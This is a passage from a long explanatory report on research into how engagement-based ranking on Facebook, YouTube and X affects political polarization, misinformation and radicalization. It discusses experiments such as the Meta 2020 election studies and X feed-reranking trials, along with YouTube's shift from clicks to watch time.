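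Stone was right that the divisions are older than Facebook. Americans' dislike of supporters of the opposing party, known as affective polarization, has grown by an average of about 0.02 standard deviations a year since 1978. Facebook could not have started that trend, but it could have accelerated it.

### Testing the feed during the 2020 election

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta employees ran experiments on how Facebook and Instagram affect what their users think. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication. However, Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who monitored the project, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that he also called the studies rigorous and carefully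 checked.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton (2023), where Guess works. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw about half as much uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Their political knowledge, affective polarization and disagreement over policy issues did not change significantly.

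The increase in untrustworthy content doesn't necessarily contradict the leaked documents. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* points out that besides rewarding engagement, Facebook's ranking lowered posts from sources that repeatedly shared misinformation. A chronological feed removes both the engagement weights and these penalties, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Facebook's change to the angry reaction is better evidence of that effect, because it altered the reaction weights and left the penalties in place.

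In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), the researchers removed reshared posts from some users' feeds, also for three months. This is the closest test of the complaint by Facebook's data scientists. Participants came from a pool of 193,880 people who had agreed to take part, 1.3 percent of those who saw the invitation. Without reshares, users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. Figures in Iyer's primer imply that they spent about 5 percent less time on Facebook.

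Users whose feeds no longer included reshares also knew less about recent news, evidently because reshares had been spreading accurate reports along with false ones. Political polarization again did not change significantly.

**Fewer like-minded sources.** In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly see posts from their own side. Their experiment had 23,377 participants and also lasted three months. For the treatment group, they lowered the rank of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, which cut these posts from 54 to 36 percent of what users saw. Time on Facebook barely changed. Content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation fell from 0.76 to 0.55 percent of views, or from about two posts a day to a little over one.

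The researchers found no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes and beliefs. For affective polarization, their estimate was within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. One reason may be that users became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change. Political content also made up only about 7 percent of what the median user saw on Facebook.

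*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest deactivation experiment so far. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The results therefore measure the effect of about five extra weeks off the platform.

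People who left Facebook scored about 0.1 standard deviations lower on news knowledge, nearly a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. They seemed slightly better at recognizing false stories, and fewer believed that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, but this improvement did not meet the study's threshold for significance. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) also found that people lost political knowledge when they left Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election. Facebook seems to spread both true and false information, so it is hard to say whether its users are better or worse informed overall.

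Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.03 standard deviations, which again was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. They describe the effect as close to zero, though it equals about a year and a half of the average growth in American affective polarization since 1978. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to about three years of that growth.

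An earlier deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, had found a clearer reduction of 0.10 standard deviations in disagreement over issues. Allcott and colleagues suggest that during a presidential election people hear about politics everywhere, so leaving Facebook makes less difference.

### Facebook's ranking changed during the study

The ranked feed in these experiments differed from the feed of 2018. Facebook had already weakened downstream MSI for political and health posts in the spring of 2020, and it planned to stop counting the angry reaction around October 1, a week after the feed experiments began. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary emergency measures, which it called "break-glass" changes. Some of them made news from untrustworthy sources less visible.

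*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argues that these measures undermine the chronological feed study. That study, by Guess and colleagues, compared the chronological feed with Facebook's normal ranking but didn't report that the normal ranking changed partway through. Using separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent after the election. Readers of the original study might therefore conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation, when some of the protection was temporary.

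Their numbers also suggest that the emergency measures explain only part of the difference between the feeds. Guess and colleagues found that the ranked feed had 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the measures caused the full drop of 24 percent and were in force for the whole experiment, the ranked feed would still have had about 22 percent less without them (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). The measures covered only part of the period, so the remaining difference was probably larger. This calculation is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of false election stories may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

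Science published a letter from the original authors alongside the criticism, Courthouse News reported. They had already acknowledged in their 2023 paper that their results might have differed if they had compared other ranking systems. Bagchi and colleagues consider that general caution inadequate because the comparison feed changed during the study. Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly disclosed changing its algorithm in this period, but that the researchers hadn't discussed it widely. The public still has descriptions of only 12 of the 63 measures, according to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures*.

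The objection matters more for the findings on what people saw than for those on what they believed, partly because of a newer result from the same project. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) reduced users' exposure to untrustworthy sources in their feeds by about 70 percent for several months and found no measurable effect on a long list of outcomes, even among people who had been seeing a lot of such content. If a cut that large had no detectable effect on attitudes in that time, the emergency measures probably don't explain why the chronological feed had none either.

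These results also fit a review by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, who concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content and that exposure is concentrated among a small fringe who look for it. A fringe can still do serious damage, and an average across 20,000 volunteers is not a good way to detect that damage.

### Three months and ten years

The experiments are strong evidence against the claim that Facebook's ranking keeps people polarized from day to day and that changing it would calm them down within weeks. They provide much less evidence about what a decade of engagement ranking did.

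One reason is that the participants had been using Facebook for years. If the feed made someone dislike the other party in 2016, she might well still dislike it after three months of chronological posts in 2020. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture effects from earlier use or effects that build up over years, though they found no difference between newer and long-time users. An experiment on X also raised the possibility that switching off a ranked feed doesn't reveal how it has already changed people's opinions.

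These experiments share a more serious limitation with A/B tests. When publishers and parties adapt to a ranking, both groups read what they write, so comparing the groups can miss the effect of that adaptation. If the 2018 change did lead the Polish party to make 80 percent of its posts negative, followers with a chronological feed would still get those posts, because the party would still be writing for everyone else's ranked feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the chronological feed study. Deactivation doesn't avoid the problem, since a person who leaves Facebook still hears the same politicians on television.

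The experiment could miss much of Facebook's effect on polarization. At the average rate since 1978, affective polarization grows by about 0.2 standard deviations in ten years. Suppose, for illustration, that Facebook caused a quarter of that, or 0.05 standard deviations, mostly by changing how politicians and news outlets talk. Five weeks without Facebook would undo very little of it, so the measured effect would be close to zero, as it would be if Facebook had caused none of the increase.

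To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to change the ranking for entire countries and watch how parties and publishers responded. Facebook came close to this in 2018, when it ran a different mix of MSI and video in 11 countries. But it chose those countries to improve its own metrics rather than at random, so even a careful comparison of their politics with that of other countries would be hard to interpret.

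## YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time

Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to stop a fall in engagement. YouTube, which Google owns, had made a bolder change in 2012, when it switched its target from clicks to watch time and accepted a sudden drop in clicks.

When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team was training the recommender system to get as many clicks as possible. Views rose sharply, but many came from frustrated people. In an interview for Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, he described someone looking for footage of a recent fight. She clicks on a video whose preview image shows a punch landing, but finds a man in his living room talking about the punch. If she tries four such videos before finding the fight, YouTube counts five views, whereas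 it would have counted only one if it had shown her the fight first.

On March 15, 2012, YouTube began choosing recommendations by watch time. Daily views immediately fell by about 20 percent. Goodrow said as many people visited as before and they watched for longer. A man whose videos Goodrow considered misleading phoned to complain that he had quit his job to make them and could no longer pay his mortgage.

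YouTube told creators in 2012 that the new system also favored videos that lengthened a viewer's whole visit, including whatever she watched afterwards. This is a step toward the kind of system Stuart Russell warned about, although it covers a single visit and he was worried about a period of months.

YouTube seems to have made this change voluntarily. It wanted happier viewers and more advertising revenue, and the two goals were compatible because misled viewers leave before YouTube can show them many ads. Softpedia reported in 2012 that total time on the site had fallen along with views, which contradicts YouTube's account. Any fall was probably brief, because by 2015 YouTube was reporting that watch time grew 50 percent a year.

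### A billion hours a day

In the fall of 2012, YouTube's chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his deputies set a target of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time. According to The Information, they told employees that the target mattered more than any other metric, including revenue. YouTube reached it in October 2016.

Goodrow celebrated the billion hours the following February in *You know what's cool?*, writing that they represented people's enjoyment of the videos. Some of them surely did, but the total also included hours viewers wished they had spent on something else.

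The target also narrowed what employees thought about. The Daily Herald's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2019, drew on interviews with more than 20 current and recent employees. A former senior manager recalled that staff were so busy trying to meet their goals that they may never have looked up. At a conference in 2017, someone asked Paul Covington, a Google engineer who had helped design the recommender system, how his team chose its goals. He answered that the product division names a metric, "and then we go and increase it."

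### What satisfaction surveys fixed

YouTube says it changed its recommendations again in 2016 to focus on satisfaction. Explaining the reasoning in a 2021 post for YouTube, Goodrow wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and that the company didn't want people to regret their viewing. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts time spent on videos that get four or five stars as "valued watchtime." Because few people answer, YouTube trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings and checks it against real answers held out of training.

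To see the effect of each metric, suppose YouTube could recommend any of four videos to a viewer who likes conspiracy theories. The numbers are invented, and the last two columns give average minutes per recommendation.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Chance of 4 or 5 stars | Watch time | Valued watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man talking about a fight, misleading thumbnail | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
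| Footage of the fight | 0.10 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Clips of car crashes | 0.10 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Film claiming the moon landing was fake | 0.04 | 40 | 0.9 | 1.60 | 1.44 |

Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first. Ranking by watch time puts it last, but moves the car crashes, which the viewer will probably regret watching, above the fight she wanted to see. Valued watch time corrects that order. But the moon film, which came last on clicks, comes first on both of the later metrics, because she enjoys it and the survey has no question about whether it is true.

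Goodrow acknowledged this problem, noting that people may be very satisfied by videos claiming the Earth is flat. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) quotes the Stanford researcher Becca Lewis on Red Ice TV, a channel whose critics accuse it of promoting white supremacy. The channel's latest videos had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Viewers can also dislike a video for reasons unrelated to its content. In December 2018, they disliked YouTube's own year-in-review video to protest the company's policies.

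Search Engine Journal reported in 2025 that YouTube uses the surveys alongside clicks and watch time, but the company hasn't published how much weight it gives each one. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, argues that engagement still takes priority.

### Advertisers, reporters and the 2019 change

Before he left Google in 2016, the privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger proposed that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. The proposal went to YouTube's head of policy, and the company turned it down. Other employees who raised alarms told Bloomberg that they got a similar response and that leaders feared losing engagement. A YouTube spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above everything else.

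In March 2017, advertisers began boycotting YouTube after press reports that their ads were running beside extremist videos. YouTube responded by removing ads from videos it considered questionable, which cost some channels millions of dollars. In November, it cut thousands of channels off from advertising or removed them from the site. The boycott was still going on, but the Daily Herald attributed the November cuts mainly to press coverage of disturbing videos aimed at children. One of the worst channels, Toy Freaks, had more than eight million subscribers, and a former employee called such videos an "open secret" inside the company.

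A boycott is a form of market pressure, but advertisers had a narrower interest than viewers. An advertiser wants its ads kept off extremist videos, and YouTube can do that while still recommending those videos.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also rejected a plan that might have made things worse. In October 2017, Susan Wojcicki, who had succeeded Kamangar, proposed paying creators according to engagement, even for videos without ads. Two people familiar with the discussion said Pichai worried in part that the plan would show people more of what they already believed, while a third said it was too complicated.

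On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less of what it calls borderline content, much as Zunger had proposed. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about the September 11 attacks. People could still find the videos by searching, and channels' subscribers could still have them recommended. *Up Next* (Kelleher, 2019) points out that BuzzFeed had published an exposé of YouTube's recommendations the day before. YouTube could hardly have designed the change in a day, so the article probably affected its timing at most. But the change came after two years of bad press and lost advertising.

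To identify borderline videos, YouTube has up to nine people rate each video in a sample, then trains models to apply their judgments to the rest. By June 2019, views of borderline videos from recommendations had fallen by more than half in the United States, according to Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*. That December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that watch time from these recommendations had fallen by 70 percent after more than 30 changes.

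The 70 percent figure covers only American viewing that came from recommendations of channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. It compares four weeks in September and October with January rather than using an A/B test, so part of the fall could have had other causes. YouTube also decided which videos counted as borderline. Still, a fall this large within nine months is good evidence that the company could greatly reduce the spread of these videos when it chose to. They made up a fraction of 1 percent of American viewing, but half a percent of a billion hours a day is five million hours.

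Goodrow later wrote that "Responsibility is good for business," because most viewers dislike borderline videos and many advertisers refuse to appear on them. If responsibility was already good for business in 2016, YouTube rejected a change that would have made it money. But this may have become true only after advertisers showed they would leave.

### Did recommendations radicalize viewers?

The best-known charge against YouTube is that its recommendations led ordinary viewers, one video at a time, into political extremism. (The 2026 Los Angeles verdict that found YouTube liable concerned harm to a young user, which is a separate question.)

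In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) made the first large attempt to test whether people were being radicalized on YouTube. They sorted 281 channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" consisted of right-wing activists who reject the white supremacist label, and the alt-right consisted of open white supremacists. They added 68 media channels for comparison and collected 72 million comments, which let them follow individual commenters from year to year.

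Some commenters did move toward the extreme channels. Of the people who had commented only on the two milder groups in 2017 and whom the researchers could still track, about 12 percent commented on an alt-right video the following year. Most of them commented on just one or two. The figure was around 5 percent for people who had commented only on media channels. About 40 percent of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had started out commenting only on the milder groups.

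This is evidence that users migrated, but not that YouTube caused them to. Someone who enjoys arguments about race and immigration may go looking for harsher ones on their own. The difference is also less impressive than it looks, because the comparison group includes the channels of Glamour and GQ, whose viewers may have little interest in politics.

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated a viewer who follows recommendations at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel and following five channel recommendations, this viewer came across an alt-right channel about 1 time in 25. With video recommendations, it happened about 1 time in 2,000. The simulation did not use personal viewing history, and including it might have changed the results considerably.

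Researchers then studied panels of people who let them record their browsing. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), led by Homa Hosseinmardi, covered more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 through 2019. Far-right viewers were a small and stable share of the news audience, and people's political viewing on YouTube resembled what they read elsewhere on the web. The team found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused far-right viewing.

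*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) tracked the YouTube viewing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for extremist channels.

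Neither panel shows what the same person would have watched without her own tastes to guide her. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Two of them, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West, had also worked on the migration study. The team took the viewing histories of 125 people, 93 of whom watched far-right videos, and had four automated accounts watch the first 60 videos of each history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed simple rules, such as always playing the first recommendation.

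On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real users had chosen, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. These accounts' viewing also didn't become more extreme over time. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate news. Within about 30 videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar recommendations, though they took longer to fade from the homepage.

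This is the strongest evidence that viewers' own choices matter more than YouTube's suggestions. It doesn't fully separate the two, because the real viewing histories include videos people found through recommendations, and years of recommendations may have shaped their tastes. An automated account also has no tastes of its own. If YouTube offers one extreme video among 20 moderate ones, an account that picks at random will usually miss it, but someone drawn to such videos will not.

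*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether slanted recommendations change minds. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and, in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, altered real YouTube recommendations to make them more balanced or more one-sided. Even heavy slanting had little effect on people's policy views. Like the Facebook experiments, these could detect only short-term changes.

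The claim that YouTube's recommendations turned large numbers of moderates into extremists is therefore much weaker than its reputation suggests. It is still reasonable to make the more modest claim that YouTube gave extremists a convenient place to reach people who already leaned their way.

Short video could work differently, because TikTok and YouTube Shorts play one video after another and viewers choose little except when to swipe. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran 323 experiments with automated accounts. Accounts that first watched Republican videos got about 12 percent more recommendations matching their party than accounts that first watched Democratic ones. Because the accounts were automated, the experiments measured what TikTok showed but not whether it changed viewers'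 opinions.

### The system before 2019

Critics were describing the system that pursued a billion hours of watch time, but most of this evidence comes from later years. The automated accounts used viewing histories from 2021 and 2022, and Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020. Even Ribeiro and colleagues gathered their recommendations between May and July 2019, after YouTube had begun reducing borderline content. These studies therefore can't show that the critics were wrong about the earlier system.

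The 2021 panel study is the main exception, since nearly all its data come from before the change had taken full effect. Its findings are evidence against mass radicalization in those years. But it recorded only what people watched, not what YouTube offered them, and like the Facebook experiments, it could have missed serious effects on a small number of people.

YouTube reported a 70 percent fall in the time Americans spent on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. If the 2019 changes caused the whole fall, the earlier system was worse in at least this respect, with Americans spending more than three times as long on such videos (1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3). Outsiders can't rerun the old system, so only YouTube's records could show who those viewers were or what they watched next.

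## X's ranked feed compared with a chronological one

X is easier for outside researchers to study than YouTube because its users can choose between two feeds. The default "For you" tab shows a ranked feed. In 2023, the "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Researchers can compare the two without the company's permission and can reorder the ranked feed inside a volunteer's browser.

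### Angrier tweets, and whether users wanted them

In February 2023, when X was still called Twitter, Smitha Milli and five colleagues recruited 806 American users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each user's ranked feed and covered the page so that the user couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including how angry its author seemed, how it made the user feel and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

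The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones and 0.24 more hostility toward political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own.

The ranked tweets left readers a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected them to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and people might return to a feed that cheers them up.

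Readers may misjudge an author's mood, so the team also had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and the results were similar. A separate audit, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), also found that the ranking favored emotional and toxic tweets.

Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, which is weak evidence that ranking gives people what they want. But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, so for politics, Twitter's ranking matched their stated preferences less well than showing the newest tweets did. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the company's main evidence would not have revealed this problem.

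These differences are modest, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The study also compared the feeds at only one moment, after ranking had already influenced whom people followed and what those accounts wrote, so the measured differences could be smaller than ranking's full effect.

### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then used the same answers to build a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranked feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

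The improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on her own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so a Democrat who says she wants fewer angry tweets may mostly want fewer from Republicans. The new feed was also no better than Twitter's at improving how users felt about the other party.

The researchers got better results by breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile one, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. However, they built both feeds from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil ones from the other party that users would welcome. Nobody used either feed, so the study can't show whether people would have come back to them.

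A company wouldn't have to choose between the two kinds of preference. In *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025), users type a request such as "I want content that helps me learn about other perspectives." The system predicts how well each item fits the request and adds that prediction, with its own weight, to the usual engagement score:

score = engagement score + w × (predicted fit with the request)

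The team tested this with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. They felt more in control and more satisfied, and their engagement didn't fall. This is encouraging, but a study of 19 people choosing films is weak evidence of how millions would behave on a political feed.

### Raising and lowering hostile posts

Milli's survey measured reactions to one tweet at a time. Someone can feel worse about Republicans for a moment without liking them any less the next day. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested for a more general change by altering the feeds people were using. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the final version as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

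Their browser extension intercepted X's ranked feed as it loaded. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each one for eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. About a third of the posts participants saw were political, and about 11 percent of all posts were hostile.

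The study ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. For the first three days, everyone kept their normal feed. For the next seven, the researchers ran two experiments, each with its own control group:

- **Less hostility (727 people).** The extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and the treated users saw 91 percent fewer of them than the control group.
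- **More hostility (529 people).** The extension inserted hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, and the treated users saw 23 percent more.

Afterwards, participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw less hostility were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of growth in American affective polarization. They found no significant difference in the effects between Democrats and Republicans.

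Neither result is very precise. The data for the first are compatible with an effect anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points, and both results only just reached statistical significance. But they came from different participants and both went in the predicted direction. If hostile posts had no effect, the chance of two such results would be about 1 in 1,600 (0.025 × 0.025). Most participants also said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they are unlikely to have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

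Short surveys inside the feed showed that anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 when people saw less hostility in their feeds and rose by about 5 when they saw more. This difference had disappeared by the final survey, one day after the experiment ended. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, a news release from Science's publisher, that nobody knows whether the change in feelings toward the other party lasts.

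Whether a company would make this change itself depends partly on how it affects engagement. The 2024 preprint reported no significant effect on time spent, daily visits, or the share of posts people liked or reposted. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported after the paper was published that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. The final analysis therefore seems to have found a small drop in engagement. The two findings on likes are compatible, because people who view fewer posts can give fewer likes while liking the same share of them.

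The preprint also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that is right, a company could demote hostile posts without losing much engagement. The result seems to conflict with Milli's finding that Twitter's ranking favored angrier political tweets. One possible explanation is that Twitter gave replies much more weight than likes, and angry tweets may draw more replies.

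### Seven weeks with the ranking on or off

Piccardi's experiment shows that hostile posts can make people dislike the other party more. It doesn't show how much X's own ranking increases that dislike, because the researchers changed the feed far more than a switch to chronological order would. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking itself.

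The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76 percent used the ranked feed and 24 percent the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, so some people turned ranking on, some turned it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

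The table shows the main results in percent. The first two columns cover people who began on the chronological feed, and the last two cover people who began on the ranked one.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Turned ranking on | Stayed ranked | Turned ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
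| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching users from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization, party identification or life satisfaction.

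Participants' opinions shifted in a conservative direction, as did the posts they were shown. Gauthier and colleagues had some participants save the first 100 posts from both the ranked and chronological feeds. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more common in the ranked feed, while liberal posts were only about 3 percent more common. Posts from news organizations were 58 percent less common, and posts from political activists were 27 percent more common. The effect on opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this.

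The move toward conservative opinions isn't a harm in itself, and its direction doesn't make it more or less harmful. But users hadn't asked for their opinions to change, and a company that looked only at the gain in engagement would have called the switch a success.

It is also unclear whether engagement ranking caused the conservative tilt. Elon Musk had owned the platform since October 2022, and Gauthier and colleagues say the effects depend on the owner's preferences. But they also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favored right-wing content in 2016, so Musk's ownership can't be the whole explanation.

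### Why turning the ranking off didn't reverse its effects

Suppose a woman on the chronological feed follows her friends, two newspapers and a baseball team. When she turns ranking on, X also shows her posts from accounts she doesn't follow, including some by conservative activists. She likes a post by one of the activists and follows him. If she then goes back to the chronological feed, it will still include his posts.

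Now suppose her brother has used the ranked feed for five years and followed a dozen activists he discovered there. When he turns ranking off, he still sees their posts. The experiment compares his new feed with the ranked one, but both contain accounts he found through ranking, so it can miss much of ranking's effect on his opinions.

The data support this explanation. People who turned ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who turned it off didn't significantly change whom they followed. After the seven weeks, the chronological tab would have shown people who had turned ranking on 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than it would have shown those who had stayed chronological. There was no such difference before the experiment.

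In the table, people who turned ranking on also ended up with opinions close to those of people who had used it all along. Anti-Zelensky sentiment, for example, was 40.9 percent in the first group and 41.0 percent in the second. This fits the idea that most of the effect comes early and then lasts, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two groups had chosen different feeds to begin with.

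That choice is also the main reason for caution. People who started on the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to be white and to have a college education. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but the researchers couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control. If turning ranking off had reversed the effect of turning it on, opinions would have moved by −0.12 standard deviations, but they moved by +0.02. Based on the published significance levels, that gap is about three standard errors, so chance is a less likely explanation.

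### How the results fit with those from Facebook

X's ranking and Facebook's seem similar in their effect on affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect from switching X's ranking on or off, and researchers found none from switching Facebook's off in the 2020 election experiments. Among these studies, only the experiment by Piccardi's team changed how people felt about the other party.

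In Piccardi's study, the researchers chose posts likely to have that effect and removed nearly all of them. Participants saw about 158 posts a day, roughly 17 of them hostile, and the treatment removed about 15 of those. To take part, people needed a feed that was at least 5 percent political, which excluded about a quarter of those screened. The chronological feed on Facebook removed a smaller share of such content, and the typical Facebook user saw little politics anyway. The effects of Piccardi's treatment should therefore be easier to detect.

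The studies also differed in timing. Milli's team asked for reactions right after each tweet, and Piccardi's asked for feelings during the week and the day after it ended. The Facebook experiments ran for three months. If the effect of a hostile post fades within days, frequent surveys will detect it and later ones may not. Such an effect would still be harmful, since people who see hostile posts every day would keep feeling it, but feeds would add less to polarization over the years than the "three years" comparison suggests.

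The contrast between X and Facebook on opinions needs a different explanation, which could be the direction of the switch. The Facebook study only turned ranking off, and turning it off on X didn't change opinions either. The University of St.Gallen, where one of Gauthier's co-authors works, suggests that views on current issues change faster than political identities. This may explain why opinions about Trump and Ukraine changed within seven weeks while party loyalty didn't, but it doesn't explain why the Facebook study found no change in disagreement over policy issues.

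Gauthier and colleagues think this also helps explain why some deactivation experiments have found political effects. People who leave the platform stop seeing all the accounts they follow, including those they found through the ranked feed.

These results don't show that turning on Facebook's ranking would have changed anyone's opinions, because X is more political than Facebook and its ranking favored one side. To test that, researchers would need people who had never used a ranked feed, and few are left on any large platform. In a commentary that Beckwith quotes, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn against applying results from one platform to another, or from Twitter four years ago to X today.

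### More use and fewer advertisers

The evidence that ranking increases use is fairly strong. Twitter found this in internal tests, and so did Gauthier and colleagues, who had no connection to the company. The users they studied spent more time on X when switched to the ranked feed, even though they had changed a setting to get the chronological one. They were no more satisfied with their lives afterwards, although a company that judged by behavior would conclude that they had been wrong to choose the chronological feed.

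X's advertising business still shrank. In July 2023, Musk wrote that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. That November, several large companies, including IBM, Apple and Disney, stopped advertising on X after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and the watchdog group Media Matters reported finding ads beside pro-Nazi posts.

Advertisers left X because of Musk's conduct and the posts that appeared near their ads. As in the YouTube boycott, they had little reason to care whether ranking made users angrier or changed their opinions, so X's losses don't show that engagement ranking was bad for business. Ranking probably kept use from falling further during that time.

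After the boycott, X kept engagement ranking in the new code it released in January 2026. The three studies tested versions of the feed from 2023 and 2024, so the effect sizes they found, and especially the conservative tilt, may no longer hold.

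## Instagram and teenagers: health evidence, revenue and lawsuits

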